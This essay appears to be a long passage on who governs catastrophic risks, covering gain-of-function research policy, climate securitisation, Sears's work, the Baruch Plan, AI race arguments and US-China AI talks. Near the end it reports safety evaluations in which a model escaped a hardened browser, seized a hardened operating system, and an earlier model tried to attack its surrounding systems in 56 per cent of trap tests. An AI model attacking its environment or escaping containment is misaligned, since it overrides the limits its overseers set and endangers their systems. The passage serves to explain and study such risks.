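By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, and both had submitted papers to leading journals. Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of such research, recalls in *Headwinds and harm* that journalists reported the work first and the public then picked it up.

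The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the papers would help someone start a pandemic. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised publishing the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not censor anyone, but the journals held the papers back. Influenza researchers then paused this kind of work voluntarily for about a year.

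In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the two papers, heard a classified briefing and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Government staff had decided what the board would hear before it voted. In a letter that soon leaked, Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that outcome.

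By then the experiments were over, so the board could advise only on publication. The NIH had already approved the experiments when it funded them. The government responded that same month with its first policy requiring agencies to look for such projects before and during funding.

The Dutch authorities treated Fouchier's paper as a possible aid to weapons-makers and required an export licence. He obtained one, but his institution challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the licence had been necessary, because the institution already had it.

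### A pause, a panel and a new policy

In the summer of 2014, workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and old vials of smallpox turned up in an NIH storeroom. These incidents undermined the assurance that government laboratories were careful, though neither involved experiments to make a pathogen more dangerous. In October the Obama White House stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The biosecurity board then spent well over a year considering such research, partly in public meetings.

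The White House announced the pause, but NIH staff decided which projects it covered. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an internal committee considered a proposal in 2016 for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The committee discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and allowed it to proceed. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group hostile to the NIH, and its account does not show that the experiments harmed anyone. But it suggests that the few officials who interpreted a definition could matter as much as the president's staff who ordered the pause.

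The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework. According to Reason (2025), funding could resume if a department-level panel had weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. The department did not publish the panel's membership. Only a few projects reached the panel, because the funding agency had to refer them. Critics cited the small number as proof that the system was failing. It could also mean that few scientists were proposing such work, and outsiders had no good way to tell which explanation was right.

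COVID-19 greatly increased public concern because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, which remains unproven. But the rules did not change until May 2024, when the White House science office issued a broader policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the policy combined two review systems, one for research that someone could misuse and one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it.

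### The executive order of May 2025

The day before the policy was due to start, President Trump replaced it by signing the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In the order, he warned that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause widespread deaths and weaken national security, and he accused the Biden administration of lax oversight at home and of paying for research in China. The science had not changed since the previous May, so it was a security claim and a change of government that together moved the issue, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

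The order required the director of the White House science office to write the new rules with the national security adviser and the heads of the relevant agencies. Federal funding for the research was to stop in the meantime. The director was to write the guidance for that suspension with the budget office and the national security adviser, but only had to consult the health secretary, whose department had run the 2017 reviews. Within two days the NIH had stopped accepting applications for such research.

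This was the kind of securitised decision-making that Floyd calls executive unilateralism, but the means were ordinary. Trump invoked no emergency statute, and agencies were to suspend projects under the existing terms of their grants.

The order imposed a suspension much faster than it produced new rules. It gave the science office 120 days, until early September 2025, to produce a replacement policy. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. By then, a suspension meant to last four months had lasted over a year.

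### The position at the end of 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily. If a project only has the potential for such an outcome, a single government-wide body must review it before an agency can fund it.

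Unlike the space launch rules, the policy sets no numerical trigger. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and two careful biologists could disagree about whether that means one in ten or one in a thousand. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* calls the line between potential and substantial risk critical because funding depends on it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will cause confusion. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria.

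The policy is also less absolute than its title suggests. Its opening states that nobody should ever do research whose benefits clearly fail to outweigh its risks. But under a footnote to the definition, officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures against the harm it might do, so a reviewer who thinks a project valuable enough could conclude that it is not "dangerous". The American Society for Microbiology still expects the ban to do damage. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

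Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body. The policy sets the deadline for issuing guidance at 17 November in one passage and mid-January 2027 in another. The 2025 suspension continues until both the review body and the guidance are in place. It is unclear whether the agencies met the autumn deadlines.

| Step | Process | Who decided | Who had little or no say |
|---|---|---|---|
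| Votes on the influenza papers, 2011–12 | Technocratic, on a question about security | Expert board advised; journals and authors acted on the advice | The public; countries where the virus was killing people |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Precautionary order, then technocratic | White House; NIH staff judged which projects it covered | Congress; scientists whose funding stopped |
| Review framework, 2017 | Technocratic | Health department, with an internal panel | The public, who could not see who was on the panel |
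| Policy of May 2024 | Technocratic | White House science office | Congress, which did not vote on its terms |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Securitised, after a change of government | President, with science, budget and security staff | Congress; universities |
| Policy of July 2026 | Mixed | White House set the ban; review body advises; agencies fund | Congress; people who live near laboratories |

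Congress appears so often in the last column partly because it has not acted. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, although a separate programme controls certain listed agents. A bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a security board inside the executive branch to review proposed funding. Members of Congress have been more active in arguing about the past. The day after the NIH announced the new policy, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, the former head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, about the pandemic. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports that he declined to answer dozens of questions, citing his right not to incriminate himself.

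Without a general law, every administration has governed this research mainly by attaching conditions to federal money. Most privately funded work has therefore stayed outside the rules, as it did when the NIH first regulated recombinant DNA in 1976. The 2025 order asked for a legislative proposal within 180 days to close any such gaps. More than a year later, the U.S. Government policy still said that a complete ban needed further legislation, and left private research to a working group. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) gave the same account in mid-November.

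The NIH has meanwhile used a more open process for ordinary laboratory safety. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes six regional listening sessions and invites comments on a draft that would replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The city code of Cambridge, Massachusetts, will keep the old guidelines in force there even if the NIH replaces them.

### Climate change and the language of catastrophe

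Emergency rule does not always follow when leaders talk about mass death, though the 2025 order could suggest that it does. Leaders have talked about climate change in this way for years, and emissions have kept rising. John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, called it an urgent threat to national security, and the head of the United Nations has described it as a time bomb. Yet *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (McLaren and Corry, 2023) points out that governments have not imposed carbon rationing at home or used cyberattacks to shut down heavily polluting activities abroad.

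In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Methmann and Rothe examined how people involved in global climate politics discussed security, cutting emissions and adapting to warming. They found apocalyptic language followed by piecemeal, technocratic measures typical of risk management. They argue that the two belong together because the prospect of catastrophe justifies the role of risk managers. They compare risk managers to the Christian clergy, who relied on images of the apocalypse to guide believers in everyday life.

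If they are right, talk of an existential threat can strengthen experts and agencies without giving leaders any emergency powers. But policies would also be modest if the alarming language had persuaded no one, and the pattern alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Either way, the pattern is evidence against the idea that such talk is enough to produce emergency rule, but not against the Copenhagen School's theory, which already requires an audience to accept the claim.

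Some scholars argue that emergency rule also needs an enemy, which climate change lacks. McLaren and Corry doubt that this is essential, since governments took emergency measures against COVID-19, which was not a hostile state or group. The burden of the measures and their timing may explain more. Trump could suspend grants to a small number of laboratories with one signature, whereas rationing carbon would affect every household for decades. Pandemic restrictions burdened almost everyone, but people could see hospitals filling up and expected the restrictions to end. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that a leader's choice of words matters less than what the leader can do quickly and who bears the burden.

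McLaren and Corry argue that governments have already taken exceptional measures in climate politics, against radical protesters and climate migrants. They describe claims that *responses* to climate change threaten an existing way of life based on fossil fuels, which becomes the referent object, or the thing to be protected. At the time of the 1992 Earth Summit, for example, the first President Bush said that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. On this view, the protesters and migrants are the threat. Emissions can therefore remain a matter for technical management while protest about them comes under security policy.

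McLaren and Corry worry that the same reasoning will favour solar geoengineering, a set of proposals to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It appeals to defenders of the existing way of life because it seems to deal with warming without requiring them to change. McLaren and Corry accept that there are sound ecological and humanitarian reasons to research it, but they fear that governments could use the results to avoid cutting emissions.

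This part of the argument is a warning about a plausible future, not a prediction. The evidence of exceptional measures concerns protesters and migrants, and treating sunlight reflection as a security measure would be a much larger step. It would also change who decides. A research funder can turn down an outdoor experiment after a scientific review or a public objection, whereas a government that believed its society's survival was at stake might act on the advice of a few officials and alter the climate of countries that had no part in the decision.

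### Which process governs a mixed one?

The 2026 pathogen policy involves security officials, a panel of experts and an act of Congress, but their involvement does not settle which process governs it. Truman also had expert advice and a statute behind him when he approved the hydrogen bomb, and that decision was still securitised. To identify the governing process, it is more useful to ask who gets their way when the participants disagree, and whether that person has to apply a standard.

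Suppose a virologist at a US university applies for a federal grant for a project that might make a virus spread more easily. She has to declare this in writing. A committee of at least five people at her university helps her analyse the risks and benefits, and the funding agency sends the analysis to the government's review body, which has about 90 days to advise whether the ban applies. If it does, she gets no money. This process is mainly technocratic because experts apply a definition to a particular project, although the White House wrote the definition. It is not entirely clear who has the last word, because the policy describes the review body's conclusion as a recommendation that informs the agency's decision and does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees.

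Now suppose she wants to do part of the work with a laboratory in a country of concern, such as China. The policy forbids federal funding for any life sciences research there, so biologists cannot get the project funded by showing that it is safe. The director of national intelligence and three cabinet secretaries draw up the list of foreign entities of concern, citing a statute from the 2023 budget act. The process for this project is securitised, even though Congress authorised it and the policy has a scientific purpose.

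An agency head who considers a project critical to national security can request a faster review after consulting the national security adviser and the director of the White House science office. The experts still review the project, but in 30 days or less. Formally, security officials cannot overrule them.

The review body's independence is harder to judge. Funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials and outside specialists. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies can give it information. The White House has the final say over every agency's plan for carrying out the policy. A rejected applicant would also struggle to challenge the system in court, since the 2025 order gives nobody an enforceable right against the government. Universities can choose whether to put local residents on their own committees, whereas the Cambridge ordinance of 1977 required an outside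 member approved by the city.

The review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, which the 2017 panel did not do. Outsiders could compare those reports with the grants agencies later award to see whether the experts' advice usually prevails. But the body can leave out anything that might compromise national security, so the comparison will be least reliable for the projects that most interested security officials.

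## Whether the nation or humanity is to be protected

The American pathogen policy of 2026 bans dangerous experiments, which protects anyone an escaped virus might reach, in any country. It also bans funding for work in China, to protect the United States from a rival. A joint study with Chinese scientists on how to contain such viruses might make everyone safer, yet part of it could not get federal money. Securitisation theory calls whatever is to be protected the "referent object", and the choice of referent object affects who gets to decide.

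In 2009 Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver used "macrosecuritisation" for securitisation on a scale above the state. Their main example was the Cold War, in which each side claimed to defend a whole way of life and governments fitted local conflicts into the larger struggle. "The free world" was a bigger referent object (the thing to be protected) than any state, but it left out much of humanity. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) points out that other macrosecuritisations may have the planet or all of humanity as their referent object.

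If leaders say the nation is in danger, existing institutions will respond. A president can call the national security council, classify the subject and give orders the same day. Nobody has comparable authority to act for humanity. The closest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. A claim that everyone is in danger therefore leads, at best, to negotiations among the governments that control the technology, and an international body gets only the powers those governments agree to give up.

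### Sears's study of when great powers act for everyone

In *Existential Security*, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humankind. He warned that treating threats to that survival as matters of national security could make them worse. Sears finished a doctoral thesis on the subject shortly before his death in 2023.

In his thesis, Sears asks why states so often fail to act against threats to humanity. The abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, describes two accounts of any such threat. In one, humanity is at risk and the great powers need to restrain themselves together, while in the other, the nation is at risk from a rival and needs to stay ahead. Sears found that the great powers may reach agreement when the first account prevails, but prioritize national power when the second does.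 He named three conditions that affect which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what leaders believe about the threat.

He studied three cases in detail: the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and artificial intelligence since 2014. He also surveyed a wider set of ten issues. He counted an issue as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to authority presented it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposed a solution, but states did too little to reduce the danger.

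| Issue | Sears's verdict | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | The United States already had the bomb |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Success, at least in part | Several more states later built them |
| Biological weapons | Success, at least in part | The Soviet Union cheated |
| Ozone hole | Success, at least in part | Industry could replace the harmful chemicals fairly cheaply |
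| Nuclear winter | Success, at least in part | The Cold War was ending anyway |
| Global warming | Failure | Cutting emissions is costly even without a rival |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Nuclear-armed states never accepted the case for it |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | The case was still unfolding |
| Climate emergency | Failure | It overlaps with global warming |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Military rivalry has little to do with it |

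Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, questions in the appreciation *Nathan Sears* whether the convention on biological weapons succeeded. After signing it, the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention could count as a success because the great powers had agreed that the danger called for extraordinary action, but the danger remained, which suggests failure by Sears's own definition. Belfield also asks why Sears left out the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, a clear example of rivals cooperating.

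The ten issues cover only about six separate subjects, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The same few governments dominate most of these subjects. The detailed evidence is even more limited, with only three case studies. Each of the three conditions can favour agreement or work against it, which makes eight possible combinations, and the case studies can cover at most three of them. That is too few to work out which condition matters most.

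It is also hard to tell whether the national framing causes failure or merely accompanies it. If two governments distrust each other, their officials will talk about national survival and also refuse to let each other's inspectors in. An observer would see national language followed by a failed agreement, even if the language had made no difference. Sears partly allows for this, since his first condition is about power rather than language, but that makes it harder to attribute a separate effect to the framing.

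A good test of whether states will put humanity first would be a case in which the great powers agreed despite strong rivalry. The Biological Weapons Convention is an imperfect example, because President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Both superpowers also had selfish reasons to limit anti-ballistic missiles, which could have set off an expensive race to build enough missiles to overwhelm them. In these cases, the rivals did not need to put humanity first, because restraint required little sacrifice or served their own security.

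Other scholars explain the failures without giving much weight to framing. Rabitz, who studies the international regulation of technology, argues that states struggle to cooperate over a new technology because its effects are uncertain and some states are much better placed to exploit it than others. Agreement should become easier with time, but meanwhile industries and institutions come to depend on the technology. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) examines nuclear weapons and climate change and finds that policymakers in a world divided into states tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as permanent.

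Sears's work is good evidence that national framings will prevail when great powers are rivals, but weaker evidence that different language would have changed the result. Framing can still have an independent effect through secrecy, because a government that classifies a subject also excludes from the debate many of the people who might argue for restraint, as Truman's government did with the hydrogen bomb.

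### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to plan for the international control of atomic energy. (It was separate from the American agency of the same name.) Its members were the eleven countries on the Security Council, plus Canada.

The American proposal began as a report that Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal published in March 1946. Oppenheimer supplied much of its technical reasoning. The report argued that a treaty banning bombs would not work if it relied on inspectors to catch cheats. A country making nuclear fuel for power stations goes through most of the steps needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what the country intended.

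The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own or manage the dangerous activities, from mining uranium to producing fissile material. National governments could run only the safer activities, under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain little advantage, and the others would have time to respond.

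Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the commission on 14 June 1946 (Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish existential security*). He kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The plan would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

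Acheson and Lilienthal thought the veto clause would achieve nothing. If a great power seized the plants on its territory, a UN vote could not make it give them back, and the other countries would have to decide whether to go to war.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months after it took effect. They would work out the controls separately, and the veto would stay. Over the following months, Soviet officials objected that countries friendly to the United States would hold a majority in the authority, that foreign managers would control part of the Soviet economy, and that inspectors would interfere in the country's internal affairs. They also pointed out that the Americans would keep their bombs while everyone else opened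 up their mines and laboratories.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its industrial sites to the United States, which still had atomic bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was building them, and its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946. The United States had exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

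On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not binding, and the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. It did so in 1948, and the commission stopped work the following year.

The plan remains unusual because a great power offered to hand over so much authority. The new body could have approved or forbidden every dangerous nuclear plant in the world and reviewed what went on inside. But the only country with the bomb made the offer, and its terms let it keep its bombs until the final stage of the plan.

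A more generous offer might still have failed. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article that builds on Sears, draws lessons for other technologies from the atomic bomb. According to its author's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Truman was only half persuaded of international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, dropping the clause on the veto would probably not have been enough. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union would still have objected to foreign ownership and to the sequence of disarmament.

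The article attributes the failure to the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its dangers. In 1946 governments did not agree that the bomb threatened everyone. By the time more people believed this, armies, alliances and budgets depended on the bomb. Deterrence may also make large wars rarer but the worst possible war far more destructive, so each generation can judge it worth the risk and leave most of the danger to later ones. Lewis-Jones adds that nuclear routines give states a stable sense of who they are, which makes disarmament harder even for governments that recognise the danger.

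### Who gets to speak for humanity

Hobson and Corry object to Sears's project itself. They accept that some technologies could cause enormous harm, but argue that calling the danger a threat to humanity is a securitising move that some actor has to make, not just a description. They ask whether emergency measures in humanity's name would serve everyone or "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

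The history of the word "humanity" is a reason to be wary of appeals to protect it. Powerful countries have often decided who counted as fully human or civilised, and have used violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. Treating everyone as a single endangered species also hides large differences in how much of the danger people create and how exposed they are to it.

A second argument draws on Corry's distinction between threats, such as a particular enemy, and risks, which are conditions that might make a catastrophe possible. If governments apply emergency powers to every risk as well as to threats, they may never find a reason to give the powers back.

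Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are helpful or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon that anybody could make at home. He argues that a world with such a technology might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, including surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. Hobson and Corry call the result "pervasive planetary surveillance" and say that Bostrom advocates it. That is a little unfair, because he discusses how such powers could go wrong and presents them as what safety would require if the hypothesis is true. But their worry does not depend on his intentions, because a government could cite the hypothesis to justify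 the surveillance without showing that anyone had invented a black-ball technology.

Sears took some of this seriously. In a message that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted to "papering-over difference" in his own work.

The Baruch Plan fits the objection well. Gromyko's complaint that a majority friendly to the United States would run the authority is close to what Hobson and Corry would predict. But if nobody may act for humanity, national leaders will decide instead, and they give foreigners no say. The objection is therefore more useful for judging a proposed international body than for ruling one out. Judging one means asking who would sit on it, who could veto its decisions, whose laboratories it would inspect and who would have to disarm first.

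### The argument over an American AI project

The best-known case for treating advanced AI as a national project is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Hundreds of millions of these systems might then make a decade of progress in a year and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that superintelligence would give the country that controlled it a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over a nuclear-armed opponent.

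Aschenbrenner expected China to try to steal the models and thought that private companies could not stop it. The American government would therefore have to take charge of a secure project, much as it had with the atomic bomb. He also argued that the United States would have to race through the most dangerous stage if it led by only a month or two, while a lead of a year or two would give it time to spend six months making sure that the new systems did what people wanted. On this view, an American victory protects humanity as well as the United States.

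Critics who draw on Sears reply that Aschenbrenner is helping to bring about what he describes as inevitable. He presents China as the main threat, although the technology itself might be just as dangerous in American hands, and he dismisses a pause only briefly. The lead may not allow the caution he expects, because officials who have justified a project by the need to win will find it hard to slow down while a rival is catching up. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany dropped out of the race, and American politicians in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

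This is a reasonable warning about how such projects behave, but it does not show that cooperation was possible. If China would race whatever the United States did, Aschenbrenner's plan might still be the less bad one. The critics' best answer is that superintelligence does not exist yet, so neither country would have to give up a weapon that the other lacks. Agreement was difficult in 1946 partly because the United States already had the bomb.

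In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China also called for a national project. It wanted the American government to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which recounts this proposal, calls the loss of human control a less familiar danger of an AI race that policymakers need to recognise.

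Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses Aschenbrenner's assumptions to argue against his conclusion. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and rival governments know this, a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. The leader can avoid an attack if the rival does not find out about the project, cannot hit it, or does not think losing would be bad enough to justify attacking. Large data centres are hard to hide, and spies can bribe or blackmail the people who work in them. Anyone who thinks the race is worth running must also assume that the rival thinks losing would be that bad.

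The paper treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. An example with invented scores shows how this differs from the prisoner's dilemma. Higher scores are better for the country choosing.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning is safe | 5 | 1 |
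| Race, if the winner may lose control | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average. If winning is safe, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always more than 4p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice however much a side trusts its rival. If the winner may lose control of the technology, racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half.

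The dispute over whether to protect the nation or humanity is therefore partly a dispute about the first column. A government that worries only about its rival will score a lone victory above mutual restraint. A government that also fears the technology will score a lone victory lower, and then inspections can change its decision by raising p. But both governments have to see the danger this way, because if one believes that winning is safe, it will race, and the other will have good reason to do the same.

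In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to resist if one country tries to build a superintelligence, and they want to use that resistance to maintain stability. They propose that the great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country control, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

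The proposal protects everyone from a single dominant state without requiring countries to trust each other, but it leaves the decision to attack with each country's security leaders. Those leaders would have much poorer evidence than their Cold War counterparts. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a training run is about to reach a dangerous level of capability, so a country could bomb a commercial data centre by mistake. Threatening sabotage also does little about a dangerous system that nobody has noticed.

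*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, which Leicht wrote a week after the strategy came out, questions whether security agencies are bound to take over advanced AI, as both the strategy and Aschenbrenner's essay assume. In early 2025 the Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget. When President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend 500 billion dollars on computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. Private investors were already paying for progress, so the government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb.

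Leicht points out that the people predicting a takeover often stand to gain from one. An AI company with exclusive government ties is harder for a newcomer to displace, a defence contractor gets more business, and safety advocates may find Republicans more willing to regulate a strategic weapon than a consumer product. The prediction starts to come true as others plan around it. Leicht also thinks a takeover is very hard to undo, because officials rarely give up secrecy and budgets, and that it would let the government overrule outside experts by saying those experts had not seen the classified evidence.

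Security officials may be right about AI even if they have a motive, and they may take an interest in it simply because it has become dangerous. Leicht allows for both possibilities. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since by late 2026 Trump was discussing military AI with China's president. But the main point still holds that governments can restrict chip exports or guard models against theft without making every decision about AI in secret.

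### What the US-China dialogue had produced by December 2026

On 24 September 2026, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping was on a state visit to the United States at the time, and as it ended the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the Chinese account.

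In the texts quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the two countries' dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters less than it seems, because Trump had taken to calling all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Neither text committed anyone to limit what companies build.

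In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech reported by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He wanted the talks to protect both countries, prevent misunderstandings and help them share good methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the governments were still establishing the incident channel. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported.

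Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The agreement is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 position, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned only keeping AI "under human control", in the words of a Polish report, RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

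By December, the dialogue had led to at least one round of official talks, a promised warning channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the November round or officials held a separate one. It is also unclear which military actions count as "major", or how either country would check that a human in the other's command centre was doing more than approving a machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on such advice unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

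A warning channel could still be useful. If an American AI system broke into Chinese networks without anyone ordering it to, an early call might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But the channel would only share information, leaving each government to decide for itself what to build and how to respond. The Baruch Plan would have moved those decisions to an international authority, and nothing like that was on offer in Shenzhen. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

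## Who decides on AI risk through technical risk management

While the United States and China talk about the dangers of AI, governments have left most technical decisions about new models to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies use safety frameworks, which are published rules on which model abilities call for which safeguards and who in the company decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since published their own.

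| Power | Who held it for frontier AI in late 2026 | Who else had a part |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the risk | Developers, in their frameworks | Lawmakers in California and the European Union, who name harms that developers must consider |
| Estimating it | Developers' own staff | Outside evaluators and government testing institutes, mostly by invitation |
| Setting the tolerable level | Developers' executives | Company boards; the European Commission, if it objects |
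| Approving | Developers' executives | Company boards, in some cases |
| Stopping | Developers' executives and boards | The European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| Reviewing | Developers, and reviewers they choose | Regulators, auditors, the press |

### From a dangerous ability to a signature

OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, through each step of its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version of the framework has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs such safeguards even during development.

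In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of turning known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

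Tests like these can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, treats a single test result as a minimum for what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

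The next step is to test the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

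OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of the company's leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then makes the final decision. A committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees the process.

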